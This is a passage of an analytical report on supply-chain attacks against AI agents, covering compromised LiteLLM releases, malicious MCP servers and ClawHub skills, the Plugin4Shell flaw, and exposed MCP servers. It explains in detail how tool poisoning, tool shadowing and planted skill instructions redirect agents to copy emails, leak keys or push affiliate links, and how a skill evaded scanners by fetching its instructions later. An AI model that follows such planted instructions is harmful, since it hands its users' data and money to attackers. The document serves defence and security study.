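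A simpler option, which PyPI recommends, is to set installers to ignore any release less than, for example, three days old. A three-day wait would have blocked both March versions, which were taken down within three hours. But the delay can hold up urgent fixes, so some update tools skip it for security releases. Waiting also works only if someone finds the malware in the meantime. Researchers scan new releases on PyPI, but an engineer discovered the March malware after their computer installed the bad version and crashed.

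### Signed releases and trusted publishing

Users can pin packages themselves, but they depend on the project to adopt signing and trusted publishing. A signature lets users check that a file came from the project and has not changed since. Signed provenance also records which code and build process produced the file. Trusted publishing replaces the project's stored upload token with one that soon expires.

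These measures address the March attack, in which the attackers used a stolen credential to upload two malicious versions directly to PyPI, with no matching releases on GitHub. FutureSearch concluded that trusted publishing would have prevented the attack. That may be too strong, because the poisoned scanner ran in the same environment as the release process and might have been able to request a short-lived token. But it would have had to do so during the build, and the attackers could not have kept the token for later.

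LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing, began to separate its build steps and started signing its Docker images. On 21 October 2026 it published malware again, in version 1.107.0. LiteLLM acknowledged that this time its own release pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the cause to 27 May, when a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to a system LiteLLM used to run its own agents. LiteLLM noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found the token that let agents propose code changes on GitHub. LiteLLM had not created a limited token for this job, and the one the agents were using belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation, which gave the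 attacker control of every repository.

The attacker used this access to run build jobs that copied out more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) independently dates these jobs to the same day. The attacker then tried to make the release process fetch its package from a malicious repository. The change needed an approval the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

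As a last safeguard, LiteLLM normally required a special account tied to a device in its office to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the office-device rule anyway.

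Users could not have detected the problem with the October release by checking its signature. The signature was valid and correctly identified where the file came from, but an attacker controlled the official process that signed it. LiteLLM has since replaced its signing key and, since November, has signed releases without storing a key. This leaves one less key to steal, but the October release would also have received a valid signature under the new system.

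| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Poisoned scanner read a publishing credential | Uncancelled key to an agent system led to the GitHub owner's token |
| Published through LiteLLM's release process | No | Yes |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) | About 1 hour 43 minutes (Jensen and Wang) |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker image | Unaffected | Affected for about 2 hours 40 minutes |
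| Publicly confirmed victim | Mercor | None by 26 October |

The October attack had victims, although none had come forward by 26 October. Martin reports that the cloud security company Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service within about four and a half hours of the upload. The attacker was checking which of Amazon's AI models each account could use. Wiz compared this to known schemes in which criminals run AI services on stolen accounts and leave the owners to pay.

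Trusted publishing can also fail without a break-in at the project. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Bloom found in npm's version. npm identified a trusted repository by its name, not by the permanent number GitHub gives each repository. A name can pass to a new owner after the old one renames or deletes the repository. If the name was still trusted on npm, the new owner could publish the package without stealing anything. Bloom found more than 1,500 packages open to attack, with over 10 million downloads between them. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

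Bloom also described blocking a customer's agent as it tried to install one of the affected packages. This doesn't count as a stopped attack, because a package can be open to takeover without containing malware.

### What changes when the victim runs agents

Most of these attacks would have worked the same way ten years ago. The malware in LiteLLM ran as ordinary code and would have stolen the same server keys from a company that had never used a language model. No attacker had to write a prompt injection. The remedies are also familiar: separating the build steps, canceling exposed keys, limiting what each token can do, and replacing every secret an infected machine could reach.

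Agents change what an infected machine is likely to hold. The October malware collected tokens for AI developer tools and took model providers' keys from the LiteLLM proxy's database, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). A thief can easily profit from such keys by using or reselling the computing time billed to them. Corelight's workstation had a more serious version of the same problem, because its assistants had standing access to the firewall and other security systems. Malware in any of an MCP server's dependencies would have had that access too.

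Agents may also install packages more often, and with less review. Adebayo reports that Bloom, which sells protection against this risk, measured installations across dozens of organisations. It found about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. The figures do not show how many packages people would have installed without agents. Corelight's finding is firmer evidence of a change. Its servers fetched new code because an assistant had started them, when no person had decided to install or update anything.

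The October attack also began in an agent deployment. LiteLLM makes a package that other organisations depend on, but it was also running its own agents and had given them its most powerful token. If that token had only allowed the agents to propose changes in one repository, the leaked key would still have let the attacker into the agent system, but not given them control of LiteLLM's releases.

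## Malicious connectors, skills and plugins

Some attackers target add-ons that exist only for agents, rather than ordinary packages like LiteLLM. These add-ons are skills, plugins and MCP servers, which vendors often call connectors.

An add-on usually gets whatever access the agent has. AIR Security, which sells protection for agent add-ons, notes in *Plugin4Shell* that a coding agent has all the access of the employee who operates it, and that plugins inherit this by default. A malicious software package also inherits the access of the program that loads it, but an agent tends to have more. Badlani and Bansal (2026), in *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*, give the examples of a user's email, calendar, files and internal systems.

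Add-ons can also do harm through written instructions alone, without the malicious code that a scanner might recognise in a package. For example, a skill could tell the invoicing firm's agent to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address "for the archive". The agent may well comply, because the firm installed the skill for it to follow. A tool's description can also carry hidden instructions, an attack on MCP known as tool poisoning.

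### postmark-mcp

Suppose the invoicing firm wants its agent to email corrected invoices through Postmark, an email delivery service. In September 2025, npm had a package called postmark-mcp that did this, but it wasn't Postmark's. The company kept its official MCP server on GitHub and had never published it on npm, according to Postmark's *Security Alert*, so the name was free. A developer with the username phanpak copied the official code and uploaded it to npm. The package worked properly for 15 releases. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address.

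Koi Security, which sells monitoring of software add-ons, detected the change. An agent using the package could not have detected it, because the tool reported that the email had been sent successfully. The hidden copy went through the same email service as the original, so a firm watching its network would probably have seen only normal traffic to Postmark, but the email logs contained evidence of the copy.

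The developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the hostile version on 17 September, so all 15 clean releases came out within about two days (The Hacker News, 2025). Koi warns that a tool like this can be legitimate "for months" before it turns hostile, but this one had a much shorter history. A firm that took the number of releases as a sign of a long record would have been misled.

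Koi's estimate of the damage is also weak, and Koi itself calls it a guess. The company started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as a separate organisation. This gave 300 organisations and between 3,000 and 15,000 stolen emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads, including the clean versions. As with LiteLLM, the number of downloads is not the number of victims. Postmark describes the package as stealing users' emails, but neither Postmark nor Koi named a victim. Some organisations probably lost emails, but nobody has shown how many.

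A firm that tested the package on 16 September would have found nothing wrong with it, and pinning that version would have kept the firm safe. Waiting three days before each update, as PyPI recommends, would not have been long enough, because Koi did not publish its findings until 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but copies already installed kept working and still contained the hidden line.

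Pinning does not protect against an add-on that is malicious from its first release. UpGuard (2026) describes how a criminal operation called SmartLoader spent three months building up five fake GitHub accounts, then submitted a copy of an MCP server for the Oura fitness ring to a public registry. The copy did everything the real server did, and also stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

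### ClawHub

Users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. *ClawHavoc*, by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts released 386 malicious skills, and the user hightower6eu was responsible for 354 of them.

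Most of these skills worked by deceiving the person who installed them. A skill might offer to summarise YouTube videos or track a cryptocurrency wallet, with several hundred lines of convincing documentation. A section headed "Prerequisites" contained instructions to install a helper program first. On a Mac, the helper was known malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, chat logs and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also describes early skills whose prerequisites contained instructions for the agent, rather than the user, to run the installation command.

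The three circulating counts of malicious skills (341, 824 and 1,184) come from two sources, though people often quote them as steady growth. Koi Security (2026) produced the first two. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov audited every skill listed on ClawHub with help from an OpenClaw agent, then checked each finding. They identified 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12%) and attributed 335 to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Koi kept scanning and had found 824 by 16 February. Antiy's count of 1,184 dates from 5 February, before Koi reached 824.

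| Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 February | 341 | Malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed (Koi Security) |
| 5 February | 1,184 | Malicious packages that had ever appeared in ClawHub's repository, including removed ones (Antiy CERT) |
| 16 February | 824 | All malicious skills found since the audit began, as the marketplace passed 10,700 (Koi Security) |

Antiy counted packages in the marketplace's history, and Koi counted skills it had found in its own scans. The 386 skills in Antiy's timeline for 31 January already exceed Koi's first total, so Koi may have missed some, or ClawHub may have removed some before the audit. The two companies may also have treated repeated uploads differently. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, had analysed 314 skills from the user hightower6eu alone by 2 February and noted that the number was still growing.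 Antiy attributed 677 packages to the same user three days later.

The figures are easily mixed up. The timeline in Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) dates the release of 1,184 malicious skills to the start of the campaign in late January, but that number is Antiy's count, which runs to 5 February.

Only 12 accounts uploaded the 1,184 packages, and two of those accounts uploaded 1,067 (90%). The total therefore mostly reflects how fast two publishers could upload near-identical skills, and would be a poor guide to the number of attackers and an even poorer one to the number of victims. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total, but in these cases a download did harm only if the user or their agent then followed the false installation steps.

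### Plugin4Shell

An organisation that deploys agents could respond to both attacks by using only reviewed add-ons and pinning each one to the reviewed version. Marketplaces for coding agents offer this safeguard, but in September 2026 AIR Security disclosed a flaw that defeated it in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

Plugin developers usually keep their code in Git, a system that records each saved version as a commit. Each commit has a 40-character identifier that belongs to that exact set of files. A marketplace reviews a plugin and stores the identifier of the commit it approved. When a user installs or updates the plugin, the agent program requests that commit from Git.

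Git also lets developers keep separate lines of work, called branches, and give them almost any name. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell*, an article for The Next Web, that if a branch has the same name as a commit's identifier, Git silently picks the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore name a branch after the approved commit and put different code in it. The agent program would install the new code and report that it had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had a related flaw that let it fetch the right commit but then install something else.

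A lock file with hashes, like the ones Corelight used for its MCP servers, would have exposed the swap, because the installer compares the hash of what it receives with the recorded one. The four agent programs requested the right version but never made that comparison, which takes one line of code to add. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Organisations that deployed these programs could not fix the flaw themselves, however carefully they chose their plugins.

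The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline are agents running the flawed software. To carry out an attack, the attacker also had to control the plugin's repository, and the attack worked without a click only if automatic updates were on, as Sakis (2026) notes in *Plugin4Shell*, a post on a German technology blog. AIR also acknowledges that GitHub refuses branch names that look like commit identifiers. The branch trick therefore depended on plugins hosted elsewhere, which the agents officially support, although this limit did not apply to the Gemini variant.

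Taking control of a repository is not always hard. In earlier research, AIR described the hijacking of 925 skills, already in use on 134,000 agents, through takeovers of their repositories. A plugin's original developer could also turn hostile, as phanpak did.

### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

A skill's publisher can change an agent's behaviour without releasing a new version if the skill tells the agent to read a file hosted elsewhere. Unit 42 found a skill on ClawHub called money-radar, which offered advice on brokers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The skill told the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question. It also told the agent always to use the links in that list, which earned the publisher a commission.

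Agents using the money-radar skill gave financial advice that looked independent, but the publisher could edit the skill's list at any time to favour whichever company paid more. The skill contained no malware and stole no passwords. Another skill, letssendit, instructed agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before the launch of a new token, which the operator would already have bought at the lowest price. Both attacks consisted mainly of instructions to the agent in ordinary language.

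Planted instructions can also remain active after the task that introduced them. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) examined published skills for weaknesses that an outsider could exploit even if the skill's author was honest. Of the 41 distinct vulnerabilities it confirmed, five let a third party plant instructions that the agent kept following in later sessions. In those five, the skill fetched outside content that became part of the agent's standing instructions. The researchers built a working attack for each of the 41 vulnerabilities, but none of these attacks has a known victim.

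Coding agents are exposed in the same way through a project's own files. Many read a file called AGENTS.md, in which developers write standing instructions for building and testing the software. The company Forever Security reported a hijack through this file in October 2026. ContextCrush, a flaw in Context7, opened a similar route through the documentation that Context7 supplies to help coding agents use software libraries correctly. Agents have good reason to follow such material, because build instructions and examples in manuals are usually meant to be followed. Telling a coding agent to distrust all documentation, as the invoicing firm can tell its agent to distrust customers' tickets, would leave it of little use for writing software.

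### Scans of whole marketplaces

The widely quoted figure that about a quarter of skills are vulnerable comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which drew on 42,447 skills from several marketplaces. Its scanner, SkillScan, flagged potentially dangerous patterns in 26.1% of the skills it analysed. SkillScan combined fixed rules for examining code with a language model that interpreted the text. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes this method as the basis for one of the scanners later used on ClawHub.

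The researchers measured SkillScan's errors on a set of 200 skills. Its precision was 86.7%, so about 13 of every 100 skills it flagged were false alarms. Its recall was 82.5%, so it missed about 17 of every 100 skills it should have flagged. Removing the false alarms lowers the share of skills flagged from 26.1% to 22.6%, and allowing for the missed skills raises the estimate to about 27%. The study gives a range of 23 to 30%. The total is therefore fairly robust if the 200 skills resemble the rest, but the sample was too small to check the rates for individual categories.

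A bigger problem than the accuracy of the 26.1% figure is that flagged skills are not necessarily malicious. Skills for security testing were 3.5 times as likely as documentation skills to be flagged, which is unsurprising, since testing defences requires actions that look like attacks. Most of the flagged skills reflected careless development. Only 5.2% showed severe signs that suggested malicious intent, and those signs were patterns in the files, which do not establish what the developer intended.

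Stricter definitions give much smaller numbers. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a scan of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. That scan measured something different from the one that found 26.1%, and the higher figure is more than 160 times the lower, but Bhardwaj treats the 0.16% as support for the 26.1%. *Scan Before You Install* falls in between. Of its 2,197 skills, 610 were translations or copies, and it found 41 exploitable vulnerabilities, about one for every 39 of the remaining 1,587.

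ClawHub in February had far more malicious skills than any of this would suggest. *OpenClaw Skill Marketplace Emerges as Active Malware Vector* (Gooding, 2026) reports that VirusTotal found malicious characteristics in hundreds of the 3,016 skills it analysed, which is broadly consistent with Koi's 12%. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17%. These figures describe one marketplace with almost no controls in the weeks when criminals were flooding it. The risk was different for organisations that used a curated catalogue, or used ClawHub after the clean-up. The malicious share of listings is also a poor guide to the malicious share of installations, because users don't choose skills at random.

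### What scanning and review catch

ClawHub responded to the February attacks by having VirusTotal scan every upload. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that the system computes a hash of the skill and looks for a match in VirusTotal's database. If it finds none, it uploads the skill for analysis. The hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single character in a skill gives it a new hash. The analysis has to detect any other malicious skills.

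Unit 42 found five malicious skills that were still available on ClawHub between February and May, while VirusTotal and ClawHub's own scanner were in use. One contained 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files, and VirusTotal marked it clean. Two others posed as assistants for traders and used the same false installation steps as more than 300 of the original ClawHavoc skills. One of these had passed ClawHub's automated check, and the other had no verdict. The remaining two were money-radar and letssendit. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June it added a scanner from NVIDIA. The scanners' failure rate can't be calculated from these findings because Unit 42 doesn't report how many malicious uploads they blocked.

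Scanners do much better in controlled tests. In *SkillAudit* (2026), experts planted 186 flaws in 29 skills, and a scanner found 90.9% of them but also raised many false alarms about minor issues. In *Scan Before You Install*, three outside analysts confirmed 53 of the scanner's 59 findings. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but its overall score implies that it missed 20 of 270 malicious ones. Planted flaws and known samples don't change during a test, but a criminal can keep editing a skill until it gets past a scanner. In MalTool, a study Bhardwaj cites, researchers used a language model to generate thousands of malicious agent tools, and VirusTotal failed to detect most of them.

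A scan at upload can't examine text that a skill fetches later. AIR tested this by building and promoting a fake skill, and reports that the skill gave it control of more than 26,000 agents. Badlani and Bansal describe what appears to be the same experiment, without naming the company. The skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA because it was harmless when they checked it, and it later loaded its real instructions from an outside link that its makers could change. Badlani and Bansal add that the skill did no damage and that some of the agents belonged to corporate accounts.

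Someone reading money-radar's instructions would have had a good chance of noticing the rule about referral links. But ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700 in about two weeks, roughly 500 a day, and many marketplaces do not review submissions. Badlani and Bansal report that OX Security submitted a malicious test entry to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. According to Antiy, ClawHub began hiding any skill that three users had reported, but this only helps after somebody has noticed a problem.

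A deploying organisation has much less to check than a marketplace, because it only needs to read the add-ons it uses. Unit 42 recommends checking the publisher and reading every line of a skill's files. This is realistic for the invoicing firm, which has perhaps a dozen skills. The firm would have to repeat the work for each update. If a skill contains an instruction to fetch outside content, the firm would have to reject the skill or keep a fixed copy of that content.

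### What permission limits catch

Permission limits work best when a malicious add-on's attack needs access that its stated purpose doesn't. One ClawHub skill, presented as a weather tool, also read the file where OpenClaw stores users' keys for AI services and sent the contents to an outside address. Blocking skills from reading that file would have stopped the theft, even if every scanner had passed the skill. SkillFortify applies the same idea before installation by comparing what a skill can do with what it declares. Bhardwaj proves that, within the limits of the mathematical model, a skill that passes cannot exceed its declared access.

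The same check would have passed postmark-mcp, because an email tool has to be able to send email and the hidden copy used no other permission. It would also have passed money-radar, which needed only to read a web page and give advice. The firm could still have reduced the damage from postmark-mcp by limiting who could receive its emails, for example by having the mail service reject any recipient not in the customer database.

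Limits on the agent would have done little against the main ClawHavoc attack when users ran the fake helper program themselves, because the program then had the user's access to the computer. Keeping the agent on a separate machine with no saved passwords or wallets would have left less to steal, but only if the user also ran the helper there.

Limits also have to hold when a skill is designed to bypass them. Eight of the 41 vulnerabilities described in *Scan Before You Install* let an attacker bypass approvals the agent was supposed to obtain. If the invoicing firm writes "ask before changing the database" in its agent's instructions, a skill can supply a conflicting instruction, and the model may follow that one instead. If the agent's database account can only read records, the change will fail whichever instruction the model follows.

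## Weaknesses in the protocols that connect agents to tools

Even if the invoicing firm vets every package and skill, an attacker may still get in through the connection between its agent and its tools. Such problems are often all called "MCP vulnerabilities", but they have different causes. MCP's rules may allow an attack even when every program follows them, a client or server may contain a bug, or an organisation may install sound software unsafely, for example by putting a server on the internet without a login.

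The cause determines who can fix the problem. If the fault is in the protocol's rules, MCP's maintainers have to change them, and every product that uses the protocol then has to adopt the change. If the fault is a bug in one project's software, that project has to release a fix and its users have to install it. An organisation can correct its own unsafe installation without waiting for anyone.

### Tool poisoning and tool shadowing

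In tool poisoning, the developer of an MCP server hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), by Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, introduced the term and demonstrated the attack on the code editor Cursor.

The researchers built a server with a tool that adds two numbers and takes a third input called "sidenote". The tool's description contained an instruction to read two files first and copy their contents into the sidenote, with a warning that the tool would not work otherwise. One file held Cursor's MCP settings, which often include tokens for other services. The other was a private key for logging in to other computers. The description also contained an instruction to distract the user by explaining how addition works. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read both files and sent their contents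 to the server.

Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window left out most of what the agent was about to send. Even the expanded view hid the key. This was a weakness in Cursor, and showing the full contents would have given an attentive user a chance to refuse.

In tool shadowing, the poisoned description changes how the agent uses a tool from a different server. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and to a malicious one that offered only a tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description included a made-up rule that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to the attacker's address. Cursor's agent followed the rule even when the user had named another recipient. It never called the malicious tool, so the log showed only a trusted tool with the wrong address among its inputs.

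A free currency converter could redirect the invoicing firm's emails in the same way, even if it was never used to convert currency. The emails would go out through the firm's own account. The recipient limit that would have contained postmark-mcp would also stop this attack.

A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. Invariant Labs recommends that clients store a hash of each approved description and check the description against it before using the tool. This would catch the change, but not a description that was already poisoned when the user approved it.

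Invariant Labs considers tool poisoning a fundamental flaw in MCP. There is a good case for this view, because the attack works even when the client and the server both follow the protocol. Stricter rules could require clients to show users the full tool description and ask for approval again whenever it changes. But no protocol rule can make a model treat a description purely as information, so tool poisoning would remain possible for the same reason that other prompt injection is.

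### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They took the real tool lists of 45 MCP servers, 353 tools in total, and added a poisoned tool in each of 1,348 test cases. An attack succeeded if the model responded to an innocent request by calling one of the legitimate tools in the way the attacker wanted.

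On average, 36.5% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%, and Qwen3-14b without reasoning was the least, at 5.1%. The most effective attacks were designed to change one input to a tool the user had asked for, such as an email's recipient, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks disguised as a background rule and designed to make the model call an unrelated tool succeeded 26.7% of the time.

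The less vulnerable models were often just less capable. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8b raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following, which extends to an attacker's instructions. Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model had ignored the poisoned text.

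Wang and colleagues based the 36.5% figure on the tool calls that models proposed, without a person who might reject them, so it is not the probability that an attacker would steal something. Some attacks only got the model to read a private key, which a thief would still need to extract. But the figure also excludes some successful manipulation. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which the researchers did not count as a success because it was less stealthy.

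An attack's success also depends on its wording. The researchers took attack texts that InjecAgent places in tool results and put them in tool descriptions instead. On Qwen3-8b, these attacks succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. The texts contained a command but no condition for when to carry it out, so nothing prompted the model to act on them. A developer who tested only with these texts would wrongly conclude that the model was safe from tool poisoning.

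Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results suggest that models can learn to resist a familiar attack. Invariant Labs put its hidden instructions inside a marker labelled "important". When Wang and colleagues added that marker, the average success rate across all models rose slightly, but for Claude, the success rate of attacks that changed a tool's inputs fell from 47.7% to 6.4%. If Claude had learnt to reject instructions inside the marker, an attacker could omit it.

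All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better or worse. *MCPSecBench* (2025) tested complete products from the same period against 17 types of attack. Attacks from a malicious server succeeded more than 75% of the time on each of Claude, OpenAI's product and Cursor. The researchers conclude that MCP has no built-in protection against some attacks and leaves security to the makers of clients and servers.

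Neither Invariant Labs nor Wang and colleagues report a victim of tool poisoning. The postmark-mcp server achieved much the same result as the shadowing demonstration, but it copied emails with a line of ordinary code. A criminal who can get a user to install a malicious server on their machine doesn't need to manipulate the model.

### The flaw in mcp-remote

Some agent products, including Claude Desktop, could at first connect only to local MCP servers. A small program called mcp-remote, which runs on the user's machine, let them reach remote servers by relaying messages. In July 2025, JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* described a bug that let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine. The bug, catalogued as CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

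The attack takes place while the two programs are still arranging a login:

1. The user adds the server's address to the agent's settings, and mcp-remote connects to it.
2. The server replies that the user must log in, and mcp-remote asks for the address of the login page.
3. The server sends back a specially written address that contains a command.
4. To open the page in a browser, mcp-remote hands the address to the operating system. On Windows it passes through PowerShell, a program for running commands, which carries out the hidden command.

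JFrog first used this flaw to open the Windows calculator, then found an address format that let it run any command with any options. On Macs and Linux machines, it could start programs but had less control over them. The attack requires the user to connect to a malicious or hijacked server, or to use an unencrypted connection on a network where the attacker can alter the traffic.

This attack works before the agent calls any tool and does not use prompt injection, so a model that resisted every poisoned description would give no protection. The fault was in the implementation, because MCP does not require a client to open an address without checking that it leads to a web page. MCP's official JavaScript kit also contributed to the problem by accepting anything with the general form of an address and passing it on. The maintainer fixed the bug in version 0.1.16.

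JFrog describes its result as the first full takeover of this kind "in a real-world scenario", but it was a demonstration. The record published by GCVE (2025) shows CISA's entry for exploitation as "none". CISA made that entry 24 minutes after the record appeared, so it does not show whether attackers exploited the flaw later. The same record includes a forecast from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 5 November 2026 the estimate was 77%, higher than for 99% of other flaws. Attempts are therefore likely, but they can harm only people who still run an old version.

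Docker's *MCP Horror Stories*, a series about "documented cases" of successful attacks on organisations, includes mcp-remote as an example. But the story starts from JFrog's discovery of the flaw, and JFrog doesn't report that anyone was harmed. Docker, which sells a way to isolate MCP servers, may be counting JFrog's demonstration as an attack.

### The flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic publishes an MCP server that lets agents work with Git repositories. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three bugs in it, which became public in January 2026.

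A user could restrict the server to one repository, but the server never checked the agent's requests against that restriction. It would also create a repository in any folder. An attacker could combine these bugs to turn a folder of login keys into a repository and read the keys through Git. The third bug was in the tool that compares two versions of a file, where the server passed one of the agent's inputs straight to Git. Git has an option that writes the comparison to a file, and an attacker could use it to overwrite any file the server could change.

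The attacker reaches the server indirectly, by planting instructions in something the agent will read, such as a project's introductory file. The agent then calls the Git tools with harmful inputs. The attack works only if the model follows the instructions and the server fails to check its inputs, so fixing the server stops the attack even if the model is still easy to mislead.

Cyata also found a way to run commands, but only if the agent could write files, either through Anthropic's separate file-system server or through the code editor. The agent would create a repository, write a settings file that made Git run a command whenever someone added a file, and then add a file. Neither server offers a tool for running commands, so the attack illustrates the MCP maintainers' warning that risk depends on the combination of tools in a session.

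The flaws let an attacker read and delete files on any configuration but run commands only on some, although Cyata writes that they work on any configuration "out of the box". Reading a file only brings its contents into the model's context, so the attacker needs another way to get them out. The Hacker News (2026) lists severity scores of 8.1 for the file-overwriting bug and 7.1 for the ignored restriction, but their scores are 6.4 and 6.3 under the newer version of the same scoring system.

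Anthropic took almost six months to fix the flaws. Cyata first reported the missing checks on 24 June 2025, and the report was marked "informative" the next day rather than accepted as a vulnerability. Cyata then found the more damaging attacks and submitted a second report in July. Anthropic accepted the findings in September and fixed the code on 17 December. Cyata tested the attacks itself and reports no victims.

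Similar bugs are fairly common in servers written by others. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro scanned about 19,000 public repositories of MCP server code. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, they estimate that 4% to 20% have exploitable flaws. Some of these servers may have no users.

### Servers open to the internet

MCP allows a server to run without a login. This is reasonable if only the user's own machine can reach the server, but some people put servers without logins on the internet, where anyone can request the list of tools. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* explains that some of these servers are dangerous because they hold a token or database password and use it to carry out requests from any caller. A stranger could then read the database without stealing the password.

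TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security business, counted 492 MCP servers in July 2025 that had neither a login nor encryption. A few months later, its *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* counted 1,467. Of these, 1,227 used a connection method that MCP had already replaced. Seventy hosts offered a tool called "execute_sql", which runs database commands, and at least three servers offered access to patients' medical notes. TrendAI also found that 48% of the MCP server projects it analysed recommended storing passwords and keys in unprotected files, where someone who broke into the server could probably steal them.

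Other companies have since made larger counts. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports a search by the security company Knostic, and *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a scan by Censys, which maps devices connected to the internet.

| Scan | Servers found | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| TrendAI, July 2025 | 492 | No login and no encryption |
| TrendAI, a few months later | 1,467 | Exposed servers and the tools they offered |
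| Goldberg | 1,862 | 119 checked by hand, all of which listed their tools without a login |
| Censys, 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | Tools listed without a login; no tool tried |

The companies searched in different ways, so the table doesn't show a 25-fold increase. Censys counted 12,520 servers after four days of scanning and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Much of that rise probably came from the scanner finding servers that were already there.

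A listed tool doesn't necessarily work, either. About 90 of the servers in the Censys data advertised tools with names such as "run_command", but Censys didn't test them. Wiz notes that a well-built server can show its tools to everyone and still refuse to run them for unauthorized users. Other servers are experiments or fakes. One appeared to offer a company's production settings and API keys but was probably a honeypot, a decoy for studying attackers. Another, named "Complete-Malicious-MCP-Server", had a tool for adding numbers that contained almost the same hidden instructions as Invariant Labs' demonstration.

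Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined two weeks of logs from one small web host and found that attackers had scanned it for MCP servers and AI assistant credentials. The host was ordinary and had little traffic, which suggests that the scanning is widespread and indiscriminate. The logs show these attempts but no theft from an MCP server.

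TrendAI also writes that attackers are "now actively targeting" MCP servers that control cloud services. Its evidence is newly discovered flaws in two unofficial servers, one for Amazon's cloud and one for Microsoft's, and descriptions of what an attacker could do with them, but it names no victim. If the medical notes belonged to real patients, their privacy was at risk, though TrendAI doesn't report that an outsider read them. Organisations running exposed servers could remove most of this risk by requiring a login or moving the server to a private network.

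### How the authorisation rules changed

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no standard way for a remote server to check who was calling. The March 2025 version added one based on OAuth 2.1, in which the user logs in on a separate page and the agent receives a token with limited permissions. According to Censys, a server that used this method properly would not have revealed its tools to the company's scanner. But the method is optional, and Censys still found thousands of servers without it in April 2026.

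The June 2025 version addressed how a malicious server could misuse tokens. Suppose the invoicing firm uses one login service for its accounting server and a currency converter. If the login service issues a token that works on both, a dishonest converter operator can use the firm's token to read its accounts. Since June 2025, clients have had to name the server they want a token for, and servers have had to reject tokens meant for other servers.

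The November 2025 version made it easier for an agent to start with few permissions and request more when a task requires them. Someone who steals a token early in the task then gets less access. The protection depends on the user, who may approve every request without reading it.

None of these changes prevents tool poisoning, because a malicious server can have a valid login and still send a poisoned description. They also don't cover local servers, which get their credentials from the machine they run on. The login process also gives attackers something new to exploit. In the mcp-remote bug, the client asked a server for a login page and could be made to open a malicious one.

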